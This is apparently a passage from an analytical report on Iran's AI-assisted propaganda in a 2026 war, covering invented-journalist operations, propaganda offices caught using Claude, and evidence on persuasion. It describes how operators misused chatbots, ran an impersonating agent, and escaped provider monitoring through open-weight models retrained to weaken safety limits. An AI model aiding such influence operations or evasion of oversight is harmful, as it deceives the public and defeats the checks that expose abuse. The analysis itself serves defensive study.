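The software improved as well. Fortune recalled the AI images of 2025 as a glut of imperfect "AI slop". In March 2026 Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that AI could do in minutes what used to require professional video production. In the article on MyJoyOnline, the propaganda researcher Emma Briant said that AI tools are trained largely on Western data, which helps foreigners make things that suit Western tastes. Some of the cultural fluency that impressed Lesser may therefore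 have come from the software. But the software can't be the whole explanation, because Google's video generator was already available in 2025, when the best-known fakes showed ruined cities and crashed jets and contained no American jokes.

The net effect of changes in platform rules is hard to judge. Large platforms had already scaled back moderation by June 2025, according to an AFP report carried by TRENDS MENA. In 2026, X suspended creators from its payment scheme for posting unlabelled AI videos of the conflict, according to Geo News' *Fake Iran war videos amass millions of views as AI misinformation explodes*. YouTube also removed Explosive Media's channel that year. X's location data made Iranian accounts easier to find, so researchers could have exposed more of them in 2026 even if Iran was running no more than before.

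Iran Hayom would allow a fairer comparison because it posted in Hebrew under the same name in both wars. Researchers could compare its viewing figures from each war to see whether its audience grew while its maker and language stayed the same. But this would only show whether Iran had become better at reaching Israelis, and Lesser's claim is about Americans.

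## The Cipher Brief forecast and what has happened since

Lesser judged Iran's 2026 campaign mainly by what Iran had done before. In an April 2026 opinion article for The Cipher Brief, *Iran Is Building the Disinformation Architecture of the Future*, a contributor to the site argued that Iran's wartime propaganda showed what AI would make possible over the next five years. (*When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* is a separate article from the same site.) The contributor conceded that Iran wasn't the most sophisticated adversary in this field, but called it the most instructive because it had a working system and was using it in a war.

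Eight months is too short to test a five-year forecast. But the author wrote that the architecture was "already under construction", so some of it should be visible by now.

The author cites almost no sources, and one factual claim looks doubtful. The author says AI images of the USS Abraham Lincoln burning had millions of views before US Central Command had even drafted a denial, but the denial came out on 1 March, a day before the best-documented count, which was 8 million views for one X post.

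The article is also inconsistent about what Iran wants. It states that the goal is "never to make people believe the lie", only to make them doubt everything, but then warns that deterrence fails if Iranians believe America is losing. The aim of making people believe false claims fits the record better. Iranian state media maintained for nearly a month in 2025 that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35s, which would make little sense if Iran didn't want anyone to believe it.

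### Five capabilities and four predicted changes

The author sums up Iran's present methods with the acronym SPEAR. The war offers an example of each.

- **Speed** means getting a message out before anyone can check or answer it. Cline (2026) noted how quickly Iranian messaging took up new themes, such as the controversy over a picture Trump had posted of himself as a healer.
- **Proxies** spread Iran's message without a visible link to Tehran. The author names Houthi media. Recorded Future describes another case, a Hebrew-language account called Attack Alarm that posed as an Israeli missile-warning service in June 2025. In 2026 it dropped the disguise and repackaged claims by Handala and other hacker personas.
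- **Encryption** refers to WhatsApp and Telegram, where platform moderators have little reach. The volunteers who posed as Israelis in 2025 organised on Telegram, but on a public channel that Lesser could read, so "encryption" is a poor name for it.
- **Amplification** means attaching Iran's message to causes it didn't create. The fake Americans whom Meta removed reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian figures.
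- **Relativism** is the author's word for eroding trust in all evidence, including through the liar's dividend. Iran has suffered from this too, since people wrongly dismissed real photographs of pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI.

Little of this depends on AI, apart from the fakes. The author's larger claim is that AI will bring a "step-change", summed up as AIMS (automation, individualisation, multiplication and self-optimisation). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real example of each, but Iran's government was behind none of them.

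| Predicted change | Meaning | Example from Anthropic's report | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI runs much of a campaign by itself | A program that used Claude to write fake Bengali news in batches, and a second one that scheduled the finished videos on YouTube | One person in Bangladesh |
| Individualisation | Each target gets a different message | An AI agent that impersonated an activist in live conversations with his contacts | People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group |
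| Multiplication | Fake outlets and stories in very large numbers | About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages | A French advertising agency |
| Self-optimisation | Software learns from results and adjusts | Agents that kept rewriting malware until security products no longer detected it | Hackers probably tied to the Russian state |

The Russian example involves hacking, not propaganda, but the same principle applies. Together the four cases support the author's view that such methods are becoming cheap. The person in Bangladesh, for example, used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. The four cases give less support to the idea that Iran is the best place to see the future of these methods.

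The MEK case comes closest to the forecast, and its targets were Iranians. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. They also collected material from more than 500 social-media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. The impersonation accounts once sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

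Even in this operation, a committee approved the agent's output, though the agent kept long-term memory files that let it work without a person directing each session. Anthropic found that at least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media, but it could not establish how much central control there was.

### The invented journalists

Iran's best-documented success with covert AI in 2026 used a much more old-fashioned method, placing articles in real publications under the names of seven invented Western journalists. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed the operation, which the company called Bogus Bylines, on 8 October. Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets. The earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest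 in October 2026.

Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes how the operators worked:

1. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the draft against a publication's submission guidelines.
2. ChatGPT suggested changes, which the operators could accept or reject.
3. They then asked for a covering email to the editor.
4. After publication, some outlets promoted the article on their own social-media accounts.

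The operators mostly wrote their instructions in Persian and used VPNs to hide their location. They also gave several of the journalists an online presence beyond their articles. "Michael Harrison" had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook, and ChatGPT wrote his professional biography. An editor who looked him up would have found earlier work and several profiles that seemed to confirm each other.

Another of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", got a column about the war into the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Mina recounts The Washington Post's finding that the column came through PeaceVoice, which had supplied the Star with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and suited to his readers. Because he trusted PeaceVoice, he didn't check who Hoskins was.

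PeaceVoice said it hadn't known either, and it tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Those rules address only part of the problem, because a person could also have written the column under Hoskins's invented identity.

The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* found more of the articles. "Noah Lamington" had written about Israeli politics for International Policy Digest, and "Ericka Feusier" about Iraq and American unemployment for sites including Eurasia Review and Common Dreams. Daily Kos pointed out that the articles on its site had appeared in a section where users can publish without the advance scrutiny that staff writers get, so those placements did not mean that an editor had been fooled.

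OpenAI rated the operation's impact at four on a six-point scale, because it had reached established outlets. In 2024 the company had put Iran's fake American news sites near the bottom of such a scale. One outlet that ran the new articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social-media comments. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), these cast Washington as the aggressor and Iran as its defiant victim, and suggested that Israel was an unreliable ally. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

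The French agency's network published about 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines, yet Anthropic gave it only a two on a similar scale because most of the articles drew little visible response. The two companies made their ratings separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one real editor's approval can matter more than thousands of articles on obscure sites. The Cipher Brief forecast was that the advantage would come from volume, but Bogus Bylines averaged only six or seven articles a month.

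OpenAI placed the operators in Iran but didn't name a person or organisation. It found that their internal reports used dubious methods to exaggerate the operators' effectiveness. This is the one hint that they were working for somebody, since people who inflate their results usually have a boss or a client to impress. The operation is therefore probably state-run or state-commissioned on the five-step scale, though a private client would also explain the reports.

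OpenAI compared the seven journalists to "Alice Donovan", whom a Russian campaign invented in 2017, and concluded that the operation resembled those of "the pre-AI age" with some of the work made easier. That conclusion is close to Recorded Future's judgement on Iran's use of AI in general, and it describes something less than a step-change.

### The propaganda offices that used Claude

The best evidence of direct state involvement comes from three Claude accounts that Anthropic removed. It linked each of them to a named Iranian institution:

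- The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, used Claude to plan influence work abroad through its cultural attachés. It also drew up plans for the supreme leader's funeral.
- The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Dozens of activists there and in other provinces turned the security services' public reports into posts by personas with no visible link to those services.
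- The Bina Cultural Observatory wrote messages in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson. During the war it also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including CSIS, Brookings and RAND.

Anthropic's attribution is strong because, although the users hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers, they repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there. Some of their documents also had official branding in the footer, and public sources confirmed several people's roles. These operations are state-run on the five-step scale, but nobody has shown that the Lego videos are.

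All three followed the state's doctrine of "explanatory jihad", which treats propaganda as a religious duty. But Anthropic's evidence doesn't show one office directing the others, so their existence doesn't prove that Iran has an "architecture". Several institutions that share a doctrine but run separate projects could look much like a single system from outside. Cline had already asked in May whether Iran had an overall plan or was mostly taking opportunities as they came.

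The Mashhad operation still needed dozens of activists, and it paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Claude mainly did office work, such as drafting manuals, campaign plans and schedules, and it adapted content into other languages. Anthropic thought this would otherwise have taken a fully staffed programme office. That is a real saving, but the operation cost well above the "near zero" of the forecast.

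### The ten predictions

The article contains ten specific predictions. In the table below, "partly observed" means Iranian operators have done some of what the author described, or done it on a small scale. "Not found" means OpenAI, Anthropic and Recorded Future describe no such campaign by Iran.

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 | Closest Iranian evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated systems produce fake battle footage before anyone can confirm real events | Partly observed | Fakes spread from the first day of the war, but nobody has shown that AI agents made them |
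| Cloned voices of trusted leaders spread through WhatsApp on a large scale | Not found | One reported WhatsApp message to an activist, imitating a media executive |
| AI-built personas keep up credible histories for a year or more | Partly observed | The invented journalists lasted 15 months, with people doing much of the work |
| Blockchain hosting makes content impossible to remove | Not found | Explosive Media and Handala survived removals by reposting or moving elsewhere |
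| Personalised deepfakes target individuals in their own dialect | Not found | The same WhatsApp message is the nearest case |
| AI agents form real relationships online | Partly observed | Hackers used Gemini to plan conversations that would win a target's trust |
| AI generates whole news outlets, with journalists and commentary | Partly observed | Iran's AI-assisted news sites date from 2024; the newer journalists wrote for real outlets |
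| Thousands of conflicting explanations overwhelm the audience | Partly observed | There were many fakes, but most of them told one story, that Iran was winning |
| Messages match each person's identity and beliefs with unprecedented effectiveness | Partly observed | Operators adapted material to languages, groups and publications; nobody has shown the effectiveness |
| Amplification systems improve themselves continuously | Not found | Iranian offices planned the timing of posts, but no known system learned from the results |

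Several of the partial matches are weaker than they look because the methods were in use before the forecast. In June 2025, for example, accounts hostile to Iran's government posted an AI-generated video of the bombing of Evin Prison before the bombing had been confirmed or was even over.

The most likely example of mass production comes from a Cyabra study that Recorded Future summarises. The study found 47 fake accounts whose AI videos of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families had more than 40 million views. Hundreds of the videos seemed to come from two or three prompts. Recorded Future took this as a sign of centralised production, which is plausible, although people also readily copy successful prompts.

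On 18 September, The New York Times published the clearest report of automation on Iran's behalf. It described crude campaigns in which AI agents, running on Chinese open models, created and operated fake accounts for Iran, China and Israeli groups. The campaigns matter for the forecast because agents were doing work that Clemson's researchers had found people doing by hand in March.

The targeting of individuals has advanced most in surveillance. Anthropic reported that an Iranian unit had used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social-media posts and choose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The same kind of analysis could identify targets for personalised propaganda, but Anthropic doesn't report that the unit used it that way.

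### Models that nobody monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic could expose these operations because the operators used their services. Requests to ChatGPT and Claude go to computers that the companies control, so each company can examine the requests, connect related accounts, ban the users and warn other companies. Outside researchers normally see only what the operators publish.

Developers lose that view with open-weight models. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* explains that the whole model can then run on a user's own hardware, without an internet connection. The developer receives no prompts to monitor and has no user account to close. It can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain the model to weaken its safety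 limits.

This would suit Iran, where companies like Anthropic don't offer their services and the government often cuts the internet. In his November analysis for the Washington Institute, Hamdi Malik wrote only that Iran "may be" deploying such models. One of his examples is a group of weapons engineers in Houthi territory who used Claude to develop guidance software and built an offline toolkit that would keep working if they lost access. That shows why a group allied with Iran would want independence from American companies, but not that Iran's propagandists have achieved it. The New York Times account is more direct evidence.

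The more capable private models need powerful computers, and Recorded Future notes that sanctions have held back Iran's AI ambitions. A private model also hides only one stage of an operation. Its output still has to appear on X, Instagram or a news site, through accounts that leave traces such as login locations and posting times. Clemson found the accounts posing as Scots from public traces like these, without seeing any prompts.

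The larger problem is that the missing evidence could skew everyone's conclusions. If careful operators have moved to private models, the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic catch will come disproportionately from careless ones, such as people who tell a chatbot which propaganda office employs them. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that an operator may use different models at different stages, so even a case it catches may be incomplete. The finding that AI has mostly sped up old methods is well supported for the operations people can see, but less certain for Iran's operations as a whole.

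### Detection and fact-checking

The author predicted that detection would become "nearly impossible in the early stages" of an operation. Bogus Bylines gives this some support, since it ran for 15 months before OpenAI exposed it. But parts of it had come to light much earlier. The name "Michael Harrison" surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, but articles by the invented journalists kept appearing until October.

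That looks more like a failure to pass on warnings than a failure to detect. A small newspaper in Florida has no reason to follow Meta's announcements about Iranian accounts. Anyone who looked closely at Hoskins's social-media profiles could also have seen that their location information pointed to Iran, although his biography described him as an American.

Other operations left simpler clues. The French agency's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) described five accounts whose articles and posts appeared on outlets already linked to known Iranian operations. One of these operations was Storm-2035, whose operators kept returning to ChatGPT after OpenAI first caught them in 2024.

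These cases refute any claim that detection is already nearly impossible, but they can't show what share of operations investigators catch, because undetected operations don't appear in reports.

The article also claims that fact-checking will become "structurally irrelevant", because Iran only needs to win the first 24 hours. This claim has some merit, since many of the people who saw the Lincoln fakes in the first days of the war probably never saw a correction. Recorded Future also judged that the speed and volume of Iran's synthetic content had outpaced moderation and counter-messaging.

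But false claims and their corrections often last longer than a day. Some of the carrier fakes came back months after they first appeared, and fact-checkers could point to the earlier posts. Iranian state television eventually withdrew its F-35 story. Lesser credited fact-checkers with helping to prevent the predicted deepfake apocalypse.

Fact-checking has a different weakness, which Bogus Bylines exposed. Mina points out that an article by an invented journalist may make a legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy and contain no false statements. A fact-checker with unlimited time could have checked every line of Hoskins's column and approved it. The byline was false, and the editor would have had to check the author to find that out.

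## Effects on opinion and the case for a response

Iran's operators got articles past editors and reached millions of people with videos, but it is much less clear that they changed anyone's mind. Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment that showed people the Iranian videos and then asked what they thought of the war. In October, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion.

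### Iran's official accounts on X

The most widely quoted figures are for the accounts of Iranian embassies and officials. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, gave them on 10 June in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*. In the war's first 50 days, these accounts earned more than thirty times the engagement of the previous 50, with roughly 900 million views, 22 million likes and 76 million shares. Brandt cautioned that reach doesn't necessarily indicate persuasiveness.

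The numbers come from *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, an ISD study that tracked about 150 accounts on X (Sikora and Bodnar, 2026). Of the totals it reports, only likes rose thirtyfold.

| | 50 days before the war | First 50 days of the war | Increase in total | Increase per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8 times | |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16 times | 4.3 times |
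| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | 33 times | 8.7 times |
| Shares | 4.3 million | 76 million | 18 times | 4.6 times |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | 4.6 times | 1.2 times |

Part of the growth came from posting nearly four times as much. The average post also got over four times as many views as before, though barely more comments. The Iranian embassy in Tajikistan posted the most viewed one, a video of Jesus attacking Trump that got 24.1 million views.

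Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone can't explain the rise, and attribute much of it to the accounts' switch to jokes and memes. The jokes clearly helped some accounts. The embassy in Zimbabwe gained more than 71,000 followers in the week after two viral posts, one of which answered Trump's demand to open the Strait of Hormuz with "We've lost the keys". But any Iranian official would have attracted more attention once the bombing started. ISD could have separated the two causes by comparing embassies that joked with those that kept to formal statements.

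The figure of 76 million shares looks wrong. People on X usually like posts more often than they share them, and the top posts in ISD's data fit that pattern. The most-liked post had about 216,000 likes, while the most-shared had 46,000 shares. Yet in total the accounts supposedly received more than three shares for every like. Bots that only share posts could produce such a ratio, but it was even higher before the war, at more than six to one, when few people were paying attention.

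A more likely explanation is that the data included other people's posts that the accounts had reposted. X's data has traditionally given a repost the original's share count but none of its likes. If an embassy reposted a popular joke, all the joke's shares would be credited to the embassy, and if two embassies reposted it, those shares would be counted twice. ISD doesn't explain the imbalance, so the share total is a poor basis for any argument.

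### The White House's 2 billion impressions

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in March that the White House's own war videos had generated "more than 2 billion impressions" over a few days, according to NBC News' *The White House compares deadly conflict to video games and movies*. That would be more than twice what Iran's official accounts got on X in 50 days.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. An impression usually means a post appeared on someone's screen, even if they scrolled past it, and Leavitt didn't say in her statement which platforms the total covers. Others have also changed what the total refers to. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* gives 2 billion as the total for AI-generated content promoting the war, although the White House videos it describes mixed footage of airstrikes with clips from video games.

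Even so, the claim is useful for judging Iran's numbers. Most Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling the war despite the White House's claimed 2 billion impressions, so hundreds of millions of views don't by themselves show that Iran was winning Americans over. Darren Linvill of Clemson's Media Forensics Hub told RTÉ that the White House memes appealed to the same Americans Trump had courted for years. A video can reach a large audience and change few opinions if most of the people who enjoy it already agree with it.

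### Polls on the war

404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* reports Pew's 61% figure as disapproval of Trump's handling of the war, but CSIS reports it as disapproval of the war itself. The two differ because someone can support a war and still think the president is running it badly.

Neither version shows that Iran influenced the result. Doubts about the war were already common in its first days. IBTimes UK's *White House Uses Call of Duty 'Killstreak' Footage to Promote Iran Strikes* (2026) cites an early text-message poll of 1,004 adults in which six in ten didn't believe the president had a clear plan. The poll was probably taken before Explosive Media released its first English Lego video on 7 March, and certainly before "L.O.S.E.R." came out. Fake battle footage was already circulating, but it had had very little time to change public opinion.

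Americans also had reasons to dislike the war that had nothing to do with Iran's videos. American troops were dying, and petrol had reached its highest price of the year. In CSIS's *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, Jensen, Vacca and Macias cite an estimate that 69% of Americans were concerned about the war's effect on petrol prices.

The war's unpopularity could even have made the videos popular, more than the videos turned people against the war. A poll showing that viewers of "L.O.S.E.R." opposed the war more than other people would therefore be weak evidence that the video changed their minds. Researchers would need to have asked the same people about the war before and after they saw the video, and compared them with a similar group who didn't see it.

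### What the chatbot experiments suggest

There is no direct test, but two chatbot experiments from 2026 give a rough idea of how much AI-generated arguments can sway people.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
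- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so some users may have seen little of its argument. Persuasion outside a laboratory tends to be limited in the same way, because people mostly talk about other things. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

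The other experiment suggests that even large effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and skilled humans argue with British participants about public policy, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points. The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

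These numbers are a rough guide to the Lego videos' effect and could be too high or too low. Several differences suggest that the videos persuade less than an open conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot can answer objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the best human debaters. A two-minute rap song has room for far fewer claims and can't reply to anyone. It is closer to a political advertisement, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

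On the other hand, people replay songs, and they may trust a video more when a friend sends it. Neither experiment tested music, humour or repeated viewing. A cartoon can also reach people who would not discuss Iran with a chatbot for 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 million American adults watched the Lego videos. A 1-point shift in opinion among them would be a net change of 200,000 people, or less than 0.1% of all American adults. A 21-point shift, far more than a cartoon is likely to cause, would be 4.2 million people, or about 1.6%. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could miss even the larger shift. The videos could therefore have changed millions of minds without a noticeable change in the polls, but they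 could hardly have produced a 61% majority.

A change in opinion also doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared different instructions for a chatbot and found that the most persuasive ones weren't the best at getting people to act. Telling the chatbot to supply a lot of information raised support for a petition much more than the other instructions, but had a similar effect on how many people signed it.

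Non-experimental evidence is weaker but points to small effects. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no sign of large effects in November's midterm elections. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, which shows how hard it is to get people to listen. Tadepalli also noted that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but so much else affected the election result that it is poor evidence about the advertisements. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign operations is out of date because it relies on OpenAI's first report. No operation in that report scored above two on a six-point impact scale, but Iran's invented journalists later scored four.

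### Persuasion, distrust or entertainment

People who have studied the campaign disagree about what the material does to its audience, partly because they have looked at different material.

Lesser thinks the Lego videos persuade by telling a story. He told RFE/RL that their makers take positions their audience already holds, such as opposition to Trump or the war, and package them with catchy music until people "begin feeling emotionally aligned with them". Hackenburg and colleagues found slight evidence against the idea that stories work better than facts. In their study, human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on information. But the study tested typed conversations between strangers, which are very different from animated music videos.

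The Cipher Brief's writers put more weight on the destruction of trust. In their view, a fake can succeed even if nobody believes it, because it makes people doubt real evidence too. CSIS similarly argues that Iran's fabrications made American and Israeli battlefield success "feel disputed" whether or not people believed them outright. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026), published just over two weeks before the war, had warned of a "crisis of authenticity and trust". This explanation fits the fake pictures of the burning carrier much better than the Lego videos, which aren't presented as evidence. People did dismiss real photographs as fake during the war, but in the American experiments, politicians' false denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

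ISD's researchers concluded that the two large networks on X were meant to amuse people, and described the embassies' posts as provocation designed to get reactions. Sikora and Bodnar go much further, writing that the posts helped people "forget, or at least ignore" Iran's human rights abuses, and that this rebranding may be Iran's biggest success of the war. But their evidence is engagement, which doesn't show that the posts persuaded anyone. Someone can laugh at the joke about the lost keys and still remember that Iran had violently suppressed protests two months earlier.

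A study of Russian propaganda suggests that propaganda may also change what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Linvill and Patrick Warren about their new paper. The researchers followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. Many of the stories contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count how many posts on X mentioned both Zelenskyy and the word before and after each story appeared. In the week after a story came out, it made up about 8% of the conversation about him on average.

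A count like this includes people who repeat a story to debunk it, so it measures attention rather than belief. Linvill argued that attention can be enough, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they think. In March, Linvill had told the New York Times that the Iranians were "winning the propaganda war" (Myers, Hsu and Thompson, *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*). That claim is easier to defend as a statement about attention than about opinion.

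Each of these explanations predicts something that researchers could look for:

| What the material does | Finding that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Persuades by telling a story | People who watch a Lego video become friendlier to Iran or more opposed to the war than people who watch something else. The difference lasts for weeks and survives a correction of the video's false details |
| Destroys trust in evidence | People who see fake footage become more likely to reject genuine photographs, whatever they think of the war |
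| Entertains and wins attention | People remember the videos and share them, but their opinions match those of a comparison group |
| Changes the subject | The videos' themes take up a growing share of posts about the war, including posts by people who dislike the videos |

One experiment could test the first three explanations. Researchers could randomly show people a Lego video, a realistic fake or an unrelated clip, then ask them about the war and have them try to tell real photographs from fake ones. Afterwards, the researchers would need to explain which material was false, and contact people again a month later to see which effects had lasted. More than one explanation could be right. For example, fakes of the carrier might damage trust while "L.O.S.E.R." merely entertains.

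### What Washington has done

The second Trump administration entered the war with fewer people countering foreign propaganda, after closing units at the State Department and the FBI in 2025. By August of that year, the government was pulling back from debunking foreign campaigns and warning people about them, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

The US government responded to Iran's campaign once the war began. The military denied false claims about its ships and aircraft, and the Justice Department seized Handala's websites. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told embassies to push back against coordinated propaganda, according to DT Next's *Strategic defiance*. A cable from Rubio, probably the same order, encouraged diplomats to work with military experts in psychological operations and to use X as a key tool, according to the Washington Examiner's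 *How America can fight back against enemy propaganda*. It is unknown whether the embassies' replies reached or convinced anyone.

The most visible response was the White House's own memes, which it described to PBS as a modern way to reach younger audiences and publicise military successes. The Strategist's *What to learn from Iran’s outperformance in its meme war* says that veterans and military families objected that the videos trivialised combat and sacrifice.

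In the autumn the government was still collecting intelligence on foreign influence but sharing less of it with the public. In October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that Russia had run the most aggressive campaigns around the elections and that China and Iran were also active. Its sources were anonymous people describing unpublished government analysis. Such analysis may help officials, but a newspaper editor deciding whether to print a stranger's column can't use it if it stays secret.

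Lesser's complaint that there was no meaningful response is therefore fair for the Lego videos, his example, but too strong for the whole campaign.

### Proposals for a better response

Lesser complains that nobody was coordinating the Pentagon, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, which implies a need for a central body. There is a good case for one that shares warnings, because an office that passed Meta's findings to editors could have stopped some of the later articles by Iran's invented journalists. It would have done much less about Explosive Media, which was already well known.

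His other proposal is to teach Americans how brutal Iran's government is and answer its propaganda with "a stronger and more truthful story". This doesn't really answer the videos, because "L.O.S.E.R." is mostly about Trump, and a viewer can believe both that Iran's rulers are brutal and that Trump handled the war badly. A truthful story would also have to include the school in Minab, which the United States probably bombed. A government at war will be tempted to leave such things out, and Iran's propagandists would quickly point out the omission.

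Teaching people about propaganda in general has somewhat better support. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning helped people resist a chatbot that tried to change their views. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues studied, while a simple label did little. For a warning to work the same way against a propaganda video, people would presumably need to get it before or during the video, and the video's makers won't provide one.

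One of CSIS's recommendations is to label state-sponsored posts. A label could help with a covert account by revealing a motive the viewer didn't know about. It would add almost nothing to a post by an Iranian embassy, which already carries the embassy's name. Before labeling a video by Explosive Media, a platform would have to decide whether having the Iranian government as a customer makes the video state-sponsored.

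Brandt sees the same problem with most existing tools. She argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that sanctions, exposure and cyber operations suit covert campaigns and deepfake detection suits deceptive content, so none of them works against jokes that officials post openly. Her first recommendation is that the government track such campaigns as they happen and that AI companies report more of what they see. Company reports have already exposed several Iranian operations, though they can't show whether a video persuaded anyone.

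*Strategic defiance*, which makes much the same argument as Brandt's article, also calls for official messages that are clever, shareable and fluent in the audience's culture. This is difficult because the format favours underdogs, as Brandt acknowledges, and the United States can't credibly claim to be one against Iran. An official who responds to a video of toy characters also risks looking rattled.

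CSIS proposes a much larger effort, including a rebuilt Voice of America and permanent information-warfare task forces in every US military command. In the first 24 hours of a war, officials would release verified images, declassify selected intelligence and explain the war's political purpose in plain language. The images could help a great deal against claims such as the sinking of the USS Abraham Lincoln. But they would be credible only if officials also confirmed real damage, such as that to the radar in Qatar, and commanders have good military reasons not to show an enemy what its missiles hit. A task force could explain the war's purpose more clearly only if the government had a plan to explain. If six in ten Americans doubted that the president had one, their doubts may have been about the policy rather than how it was presented.

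### The free-speech objection

American law supports Lesser's view that free-speech protections rule out simply taking the videos down. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people submit a written request before the post office would deliver communist political propaganda from abroad. The decision protected Americans' right to receive the material, regardless of what rights its foreign authors had.

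The objection is especially strong here because so much of the pro-Iran material repeats opinions that Americans hold for their own reasons. An office that monitored claims that the war was a distraction from the Epstein files would mostly be monitoring Americans. CSIS also recommends using AI agents to find and dismantle propaganda networks, and suggests that humans review the accounts the agents flag. Human review would catch some mistakes, but reviewers would often have no way to tell ordinary opponents of the war from Iranian operatives. The agents could flag mostly these ordinary opponents, which is also a risk in CSIS's Bluesky study.

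An earlier response went wrong when a US-funded project meant to counter Iranian disinformation attacked American journalists. Washington cut the project's funding in 2019. The Atlantic Council's *Iranian digital influence efforts* says the episode damaged the credibility of work against Iranian influence. The paper recommends paying organisations to identify Iran's networks "without over-editorializing their findings".

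In August 2025, *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the Pentagon was interested in AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas that could "suppress dissenting arguments". If the United States ran such campaigns covertly and was exposed, it would have a harder time persuading people that its own story was the more truthful one.

The objection has much less force against exposing people who lie about who they are. When a government publishes evidence linking an account to Tehran, people can still read the account and agree with it. Acting against threats like Handala's is even easier to justify, since the First Amendment doesn't protect an offer of $250,000 for a beheading. Neither measure depends on showing that propaganda changes opinions. Removing satire or monitoring political arguments would need a much stronger justification than view counts.
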